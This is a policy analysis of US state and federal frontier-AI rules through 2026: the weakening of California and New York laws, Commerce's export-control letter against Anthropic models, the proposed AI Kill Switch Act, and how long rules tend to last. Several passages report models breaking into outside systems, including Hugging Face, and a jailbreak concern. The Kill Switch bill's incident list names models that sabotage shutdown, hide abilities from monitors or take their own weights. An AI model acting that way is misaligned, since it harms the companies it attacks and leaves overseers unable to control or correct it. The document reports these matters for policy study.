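Nobody has taken responsibility for these edits. Wiener's spokesman told the newspaper that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had joined the discussions. Wiener said he could not recall many details. Newsom's published advice does not explain why the audits were removed, since his own working group had recommended independent review.

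One duty that survived is unusually relevant to a halt. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models they use internally. The July draft would have made the assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. Even so, California officials may learn about a dangerous model that a company never intends to sell.

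### New York's ban on risky releases

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores called in his original memo for AI companies to write a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks.

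Legislators removed the second and third of these before they passed the bill in June 2025. Bores said existing labour law already protected most whistleblowers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates both cuts to 2026, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as passed in June 2025, already had no section on employees.

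The June version's ban on releasing certain models mattered more for a halt. Large developers could not release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with SB 53's wording, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. She reportedly threatened a veto otherwise. Bores negotiated a compromise, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

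The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also changed the test for which developers have the heaviest duties, from spending on computing power in the June version to revenue above $500 million in the final law. A start-up could therefore spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training and avoid most of the duties until its revenue passed that threshold. A company that worked only on superintelligence might stay below it for years.

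New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law, fund itself through fees on large developers, and be able to write additional reporting rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office before developing a frontier model in New York.

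That is the closest any state has come to requiring permission to train a model. But the statement covers a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 after Trump's order against state AI laws. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

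Illinois legislators took most of their frontier AI law from California's and New York's. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, and its fines match New York's. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, which New York's frontier law no longer does.

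Illinois legislators brought back a third-party audit requirement that California and New York had both abandoned, and no House member voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

Auditors under the Illinois law will check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a company that promises very little could pass easily. They will not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Still, a halt would need many people outside the companies who know how to inspect AI developers, and the law creates paid work for such people.

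### Colorado starts again

Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI imposed a duty of care on both the developers of AI systems and the organisations using them. Governor Jared Polis asked for revisions when he signed it (National Law Review, 2026). Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it on 14 May, 47 days before it was due to take effect.

Colorado's 2024 AI law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Legislators dropped its duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, relies on transparency, notice to the people affected, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026). It should apply from January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

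This repeal does not directly weaken the legal basis for a halt, because the old law gave no one power over frontier training. It does show that a state could pass a demanding AI law and abandon it within two years, without a court ruling against it.

### What each state removed

| Useful to a halt | Bills that contained it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down models and stop training | SB 1047 | Vetoed; the July 2025 draft of SB 53 asked only for disclosure |
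| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | SB 1047; RAISE Act as passed | Vetoed in California; removed in New York |
| Ban on using such a model in-house | SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| Checks on customers of large clusters | SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| Independent audits | SB 1047; drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Vetoed or cut, then enacted in Illinois |
| Officials can change who is covered | SB 1047; draft of SB 53 | Vetoed, then replaced by yearly advice |

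The most visible setbacks came from governors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York's legislature passed a ban on risky releases, but negotiations with Hochul removed it. Polis asked for changes to Colorado's law for two years before he got them. All three are Democrats, so electing the party usually friendlier to regulation would not be enough to protect such powers.

Industry lobbying is well documented, but its effect is clear only for SB 1047, where several amendments match Anthropic's written requests. The evidence is weaker for SB 53. Three trade groups thanked Wiener for "improvements" and asked for more. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* cites a Politico report that legislators reduced the detail companies must disclose partly because the industry asked.

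In New York, trade groups failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature and then lobbied Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The political fund Leading the Future had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. It donated to Hochul's re-election campaign and attacked one of the bill's sponsors, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies for the rewrite.

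According to The American Prospect, supporters of the bill also held a fundraiser for Hochul. Her public reason for changing the bill was that matching California would create a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. That is a reasonable argument for common forms and definitions but a poor one for dropping the release ban, because a company could have obeyed both states' laws by not releasing a banned model in New York.

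Lobbying and bargaining by governors are hard to separate, because companies lobby governors for their power to veto bills. Fear of federal action is easier to judge, and it explains little about why the frontier laws were weakened. California weakened SB 1047 in 2024, while the Biden administration was writing its own reporting rules, and cut parts of SB 53 about two months after the US Senate rejected the moratorium.

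It is less clear whether New York held under pressure, because news of Hochul's rewrite broke just before Trump signed his order on state laws. But she copied SB 53, which the leaked draft of that order had criticised by name, so she probably wasn't trying to avoid federal attention. She signed the act a week after Trump's order. Illinois went further still the following summer.

Colorado is the strongest example of federal influence on a state AI law. Ropes & Gray attributes the law that replaced the state's AI Act to scrutiny from both the federal government and Governor Polis. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act as a sign of the same worry about overregulation. But Colorado had begun retreating from the original act before the federal lawsuit.

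### Laws that ask less have lasted better

So far, the state AI laws that require the least of companies have lasted best. Colorado's duty of care never applied to anyone. New York's ban on risky releases was law for 98 days and never applied either. California's publication requirements have been in force for 11 months, and no legislature or court has removed them.

The leading developers have little reason to fight those duties. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A $1 million fine is also small for these companies, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours. SB 53 also has some value for companies that already comply, because it makes it harder for competitors to save money by abandoning their safety plans.

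The number of companies a law covers may affect whether it survives as much as the size of the burden does. Colorado's law applied to ordinary employers and lenders, while the San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies covered by SB 53. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found 33 broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's in 2025 and says they made little progress. Two of that year's dozen AI safety bills became law. But a narrow scope does not protect a demanding bill from opposition. SB 1047 also covered very few developers and still drew 165 registered opponents.

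Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to provide any evidence about enforcement, and legislators removed most of the demanding provisions before they could be tested. This short record is stronger evidence that strict rules have trouble getting through state politics than that they fail once companies have to obey them.

This is discouraging for a halt. A ban on large training runs would end the covered companies' most important work, so SB 53's survival is very weak evidence about whether such a ban would survive. New York's release ban is a closer precedent, and it would have stopped only releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

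People who hope to tighten the state laws can point to Illinois, which made audits law a year after California dropped them, and to New York, whose new office can add reporting duties without new legislation. These measures give officials or auditors more information, but they don't bring a state closer to forbidding a model, a step that California and New York both backed away from.

The similarity of the state laws may make a release ban harder to pass. The RAISE Act's sponsors wanted the California law to be a minimum, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), but Hochul treated it more like a maximum. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) already calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". If another state proposed a release ban, companies and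 the state's governor could object that it would break up a standard the companies had all accepted.

Reports under the existing laws could still strengthen the case for such a ban. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, calls the law "evidence-generating policy". Newsom had asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

The first results are due by 1 January 2027, when California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The state's emergency office will also start publishing annual summaries of serious incidents in 2027. But because legislators counted some kinds of incident only when they cause actual harm, the summaries may leave out the near misses that would make the best case for a stronger law.

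## Whether controls returned when the danger became visible

In June 2026, nearly 17 months after Trump revoked the Biden order on AI, the US Commerce Department sent a letter that forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. None of the three state frontier laws allows such an action. The department relied on a 2018 export-control statute and withdrew the controls 18 days later. Supporters of building on existing law can read this as evidence that controls return when officials need them, while sceptics can answer that one administration imposed and withdrew them as it pleased.

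### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic announced Mythos in April. It said the model could, when told to, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic released it only to selected partners. CSIS recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what the model could do to their firms. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities and also restricted who could use it, so the first limits on these models were set by their developers.

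The White House considered making government reviews mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call (2026). When Trump called off the first version of the voluntary order on 21 May, he said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. CSIS found the order he signed on 2 June largely similar to the first version, except that it cut the review window from 90 days to 30.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models" after the classified hacking tests. The 30 days come before other trusted partners get the model, and the developer may work with officials to choose those partners.

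The clause against mandatory licensing, which Sacks had pushed for, covers only the section on frontier models. Section 5, a standard clause in such orders, leaves intact the powers agencies already have by law. So Trump had promised not to use this order to create a licensing system, but had not given up any power to restrict a model under an older statute.

Unlike Biden's order, this one required nothing of developers and dealt only with hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it provided no new money and left "covered frontier model" undefined. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release.

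### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 was a new model that Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against hacking requests. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

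Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. The government had no AI licensing law, but it had taken a commercial model away from users in less than seven hours.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that applying the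 same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier.

Anthropic was complaining, but an advocate of a halt might take some encouragement from its claim that a power in existing law could stop every leading developer from releasing anything new.

A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House about the danger. Kessler said the risk assessment had been the responsibility of CAISI, a different part of the department. The assessment is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's account of the danger or the government's was more accurate.

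### What gave Commerce the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. The letters are private, and Kessler told Congress that they do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence decision involves.

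Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the clearest legal account. Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

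Mayer Brown found several problems with applying these powers to Fable and Mythos:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights.
- People use these models over the internet without getting a copy, and the bureau had said in opinions since 2009 that such remote access is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked the power.
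- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

Members of Congress added a procedural objection. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the 2018 Act's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

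The statute was therefore a poor fit for the action. A court might have accepted the action anyway, because judges tend to defer to the executive on national security and the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Anyone challenging the letter would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers.

### Why no court decided

The only known challenge to the order came from a Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

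On 26 June Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use of the two models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

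Legion then dropped its suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes the company's lawyer complaining that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a complaint no judge had ruled on.

A separate dispute shows what a court might have done with more time. In February and March the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's action. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record offered to justify it "slim". That decision came about six months after the government acted, and Fortune (2026) reported in late August that a narrower case was still pending in an appeals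 court. An export control that lasts 18 days can end long before a case like this is resolved.

Commerce ended June with a power that nobody had approved or struck down, and it can send the same letter again. A company that resists will risk penalties or lost customers while it finds out whether the letter is lawful.

### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Commerce partly relented towards Anthropic. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

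OpenAI had received no order, so it could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen its main competitor lose two products overnight. Asked in July what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The delay lasted only 12 days, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But during that time, the release of a leading American model depended on officials who had no statutory criteria for reviewing it.

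### A private framework and a public accord

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review system. They finished in early August and showed it to a few companies, which agreed to take part. The administration then decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public did not know the thresholds, which models were covered, or who would get early access as a trusted partner.

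Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the system covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights the developer publishes. This gap is strange because open models are the only kind officials cannot switch off after release. A voluntary system also depends on companies knowing that it might apply to them. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefings would not opt in.

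Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump brought AI executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord does not limit the development of AI much smarter than humans. Trump told agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

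The accord is one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

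| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | Could a company refuse? | Terms published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The order | Yes | Only the outline |
| Controls on Mythos and Fable, June | Export Control Reform Act | No | No |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | None, a request | Yes, at some risk | No |
| Accord, September | None, a promise | Yes | Yes |

### The charge of licensing without law

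Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these steps amount to a licensing system. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. Congress never gave it that job, and it acts in near-total secrecy. Conner says officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president had invested. He does not claim that either has happened.

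Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

The administration answers that the review system is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims licensing. On the June controls, Kessler said Commerce had acted on its own assessment of the risk and had followed the procedure for "is informed" letters, which requires no wider review. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he told one Republican he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

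The disclaimer and the June letter don't conflict legally, because the letter relied on the 2018 Act and the disclaimer concerns only one section of the order. But Conner's description better fits what companies face. Kessler told Congress that the voluntary route had an involuntary alternative. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, adds that a company must approach the government to learn whether a secret threshold covers its model, and that taking part is commercially valuable because it gives the company a say in choosing the trusted partners.

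"Licensing" overstates how complete the system is. A licensing law would bar every developer from releasing a covered model without approval. The government has instead acted formally against one company and informally against another, and it has left out open models. Sacks warned in May that voluntary review would harden into licensing under some later administration. It hardened within a month under the current one, although the pressure came from a statute he had not been arguing about.

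### Bills to put the power in a statute

The developers had their own proposals. OpenAI's, published on 2 June, would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release but give it no power to block the model. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the system's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, resembles aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed published tests. Two days after that, the government used a power of this kind on Anthropic, but without the published tests.

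Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, drafted a bill in July that came closer to OpenAI's idea. According to King & Spalding, it would have required developers to let the government test frontier models, but the NSA's director could only have shared guidance with the developer about the results. A later bill to create an AI Safety Board would have written federal powers over frontier models into law without overriding state laws. Opponents blocked it in September.

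On 23 July two House members, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, put forward a stronger bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu had signed the June letter to Lutnick. News reports tied the bill to the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, but the draft is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had probably started earlier. The bill has no preemption clause.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the department could order any of these steps and send inspectors to verify them. An incident could be:

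- a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage
- a loss of control, which includes a model getting hold of its own weights without permission.

A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day in fines. The bill covers developers earning at least $500 million a year from the technology. At the maximum fine, a developer earning $500 million would owe a year of that income after 25 days.

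The bill would fix much of what critics disliked about the June letter. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and appeal to a federal court within 60 days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* objects that the Trump administration would still decide when to issue an order. That is true, although a court could check afterwards whether an incident had occurred.

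However, the bill would not have authorised what Commerce did in June. Tricking a model into helping with hacking is misuse, which is not on the bill's list unless the model's unintended conduct causes deaths or damage on the required scale. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified, because it began in a test.

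A halt would need more than this bill provides. The secretary could act only after an incident, and only against a company that offers its technology to others, so the bill would not cover a developer that kept a superintelligent system in-house. The listed powers would let the secretary stop a finished model from running, but they do not mention training. An order would also require the company to preserve the weights, which helps investigators but leaves the company able to start the model again. The bill does improve on the fixed thresholds in most state laws, because the secretary would have to update every year which companies and models are covered. Its duty to build a working shutdown system would also be new in American law.

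### Need or political will

In January 2025 no American AI rule let an official stop a release. The June letter suggests that a general export-control law had contained something close to that power since 2018, though lawyers had mostly overlooked it because the bureau's own opinions indicated the opposite. This is good evidence that people seeking a halt should look beyond AI-specific laws. CAISI, which had survived the revocation of Biden's order, was also available to assess the models. The officials who acted served a president who had called such controls a barrier to innovation. If they could act within weeks of accepting that a model was dangerous, a more willing administration presumably could too.

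The rules that the administration had removed would have required developers to notify the government of training runs in advance. None of the steps taken in 2026 restored that duty. Officials gained influence over when the public could use a finished model, but Anthropic and OpenAI remained free to train new models.

The letter had some effect inside Anthropic, because it barred foreign staff from using the company's most capable models for at least two weeks. This is the "deemed export" rule that Scher and colleagues would use to restrict AI research, and it has the same gap, which is that it does not restrict teams made up entirely of American citizens. All the letter's other effects depended on Anthropic having foreign customers and no quick way to distinguish them from American ones.

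The controls also targeted a danger that is unusually easy to demonstrate. An official can watch a model break into a test system before anyone is hurt, but nobody can arrange a similar demonstration of a system escaping human control for good.

The timing is the best evidence on whether the need for controls or the will to impose them mattered more. The government took its harshest action in June, after a reported jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, had harmed nobody. Later in the summer, models from two American companies broke into outside systems. If the size of the danger had decided the response, controls would have been tighter in September than in June, but the September response was a one-page accord.

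The break-ins happened while the arrangement that followed the June letter was supposed to be working. A defender of the administration could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the letter had already worked, because Anthropic had promised to report risks and coordinate its releases, other companies had joined the review system, and Commerce could send another letter if they stopped cooperating.

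Politics explains the pattern at least as well. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when Commerce singled it out. By late September, elections were five weeks away, and 73% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times reports that AI executives and investors had been among the largest donors to a political committee aligned with Trump. None of this proves a motive, and OpenAI still received the request to hold back GPT-5.6 even though its president and his wife had given that committee $25 million in 2025.

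A halt would require officials to use such a power against every dangerous project. Suppose five companies each started one, and officials had an 80% chance of acting against each, which is a generous assumption. If the decisions were independent, the chance that officials would stop all five would be about 33%.

The 2018 Act allowed Commerce to send the letter but did not require it. If Lutnick had looked at the same evidence and done nothing, no company, court or state could have made him act, and since the letters are private, the public might never have learned that he had considered sending one.

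## What makes a rule last long enough for a halt

No rule on frontier AI is old enough to show whether one can last for decades. The EU AI Act entered into force only in 2024, and California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year. Political scientists have tracked much older orders, programmes and statutes, in one case back to 1877. Their findings give a rough idea of the odds that a rule will last, though a halt would probably be harder to keep in place than most of the laws they studied.

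### How long orders, programmes and statutes last

Executive orders last longer on average than their reputation suggests. *Between Two Fires*, a study of 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013, tracks whether a president revoked or changed each order in each year. Presidents revoked about a third of them. On average, an order had a 1.1% chance of being revoked in any one year. At that rate, it would have about an 80% chance of lasting 20 years.

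Biden's AI order lasted 448 days. The average lifespan of executive orders is a poor predictor for an order that the opposing party had promised to revoke, because it includes many routine orders that no later president had a reason to revoke. *Between Two Fires* also finds that the odds of revocation are 86% lower when the president's opponents control Congress, presumably because Congress can then retaliate with hearings or new laws. Trump's party controlled both houses when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

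The details of this research are shaky. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) studied orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. *Executive Action that Lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky) repeated the work and found errors, including 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president. Several estimated effects changed direction depending on which other factors the analysis included. The finding that held up best, and the least surprising, is that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

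Federal programmes are less secure than the average order, at least when they are new. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Congress cut, altered or ended them more often after control passed from one party to the other, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a programme in its first ten years had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing into something else. At 4.5% a year, about 63% of programmes would get through their first decade intact.

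The risk that a major statute will be repealed also seems to rise for about ten years after enactment and then fall steadily. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa reports this pattern in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), based on landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006. Good Authority, a political science site, puts the peak risk at 13%, probably per two-year Congress, since Ragusa measured time that way.

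Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed even one provision, so large laws were likely to count. He estimated that if Republicans won only the House, the next Congress would have a 52% chance of repealing some part of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement that Ragusa had mentioned as a likely target. The repeal barely affected the rest of the act. A halt law would be shorter but more fragile, because repealing a single clause, such as the definition of a covered training run, could leave nothing to enforce.

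Complete reversals are much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012. Their summary for the London School of Economics, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), explains that repeals come in bursts, when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. Congress also often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. If Congress passed a halt after a frightening AI incident, it might likewise repeal the law once people were no longer afraid.

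Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Supporters of a halt therefore can't count on good results to protect it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from state referendums. An economics paper summarised in *How long do policy changes matter* compares more than 800 policies that voters approved or rejected by less than 2.5 percentage points since 1900. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones, which had passed later. The most likely explanation is that people stopped thinking about the question after the vote.

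The effect was weaker for policies that kept attracting interest, as a halt would. A halt would bar some of the world's richest companies from building what they most want to build, and people would reopen the debate whenever they hoped AI could design a cure for a disease.

### Giving people a reason to defend the rule

In their 2015 article *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs distinguish two ways of protecting a policy from future majorities. Formal entrenchment makes the legal procedure for changing the policy harder. Functional entrenchment makes change politically harder without altering that procedure, by strengthening the policy's supporters, weakening its opponents or moving decisions to a body less likely to reverse it.

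In the United States, a constitutional amendment is the hardest formal protection to remove, because passing or repealing one takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The country has used an amendment once to ban a popular and profitable product, alcohol. Prohibition took effect in January 1920, and the states completed its repeal in December 1933. New York had stopped helping to enforce it in 1923, when it repealed its own prohibition law.

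Functional entrenchment has worked better, most famously for Social Security, the public pension system. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives the usual reason, which is that repealing a benefit hurts people who know exactly what they would lose, while the savings are spread thinly over everyone else.

The reverse would be true of a halt. Almost everyone would benefit, but nobody could see the benefit, because it would be a disaster that didn't happen. The cost would fall on a few companies and their investors, who can afford lobbyists.

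Even a law with rich beneficiaries can lose much of what it created. After the 2024 election, Ragusa thought the Biden-era CHIPS Act and Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving because companies in Republican districts received billions from them. The CHIPS Act did survive, and in July 2025 Congress raised its tax credit for chip factories. But the same bill, which had nearly included the moratorium on state AI laws, ended or shortened many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits.

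Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) suggests a different approach, removing whatever could bring the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left congressional committees free to open new ones, which they did over the following years. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and because airlines rebuilt their networks for an open market. A halt would likewise be safer from repeal once companies had converted their largest training clusters to other profitable uses. Companies selling permitted AI products might even defend the halt, since superintelligence would make those products worthless, though each company would gain a great deal from an exemption for itself.

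Features that help a law pass can also make it easier to undo. Scheffler (2024) calls these "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in a study of the Affordable Care Act. Congress repealed parts of that act before they took effect, including a tax on expensive health plans. It had put off the tax's start until 2018, and opponents used the time to win two more delays and then, in 2019, a repeal. Colorado's first AI law also had a distant start date and never applied. A halt would need a short phase-in anyway, because developers would hurry to finish their largest runs before the deadline.

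### The odds when a halt needs several rules

If a government has a chance r of dropping a rule in any given year, the rule survives t years with probability (1 - r)^t. A rule has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years if r is 10%, and a 67% chance if r is 2%.

A halt would need several rules at the same time. Suppose it needed four: a ban on large training runs, a register of chips, an inspectorate with a budget, and export controls against countries outside the agreement. If each had a 2% risk of being lost each year, and the risks were independent, the chance of keeping all four for 20 years would be about 20%.

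| Yearly risk for each rule | One rule lasts 20 years | All four last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 67% | 20% |
| 1% | 82% | 45% |
| 0.13% | 97% | 90% |

New federal programmes were close to the 5% row, and the average executive order was close to the 1% row. A 90% chance of keeping all four rules would require a yearly risk of losing each one of about 0.13%, or one in 760. The narrowly approved referendum policies came fairly near this. If 80% of them lasted a century, their yearly risk was about 0.22%, although some may have lapsed and returned during that time.

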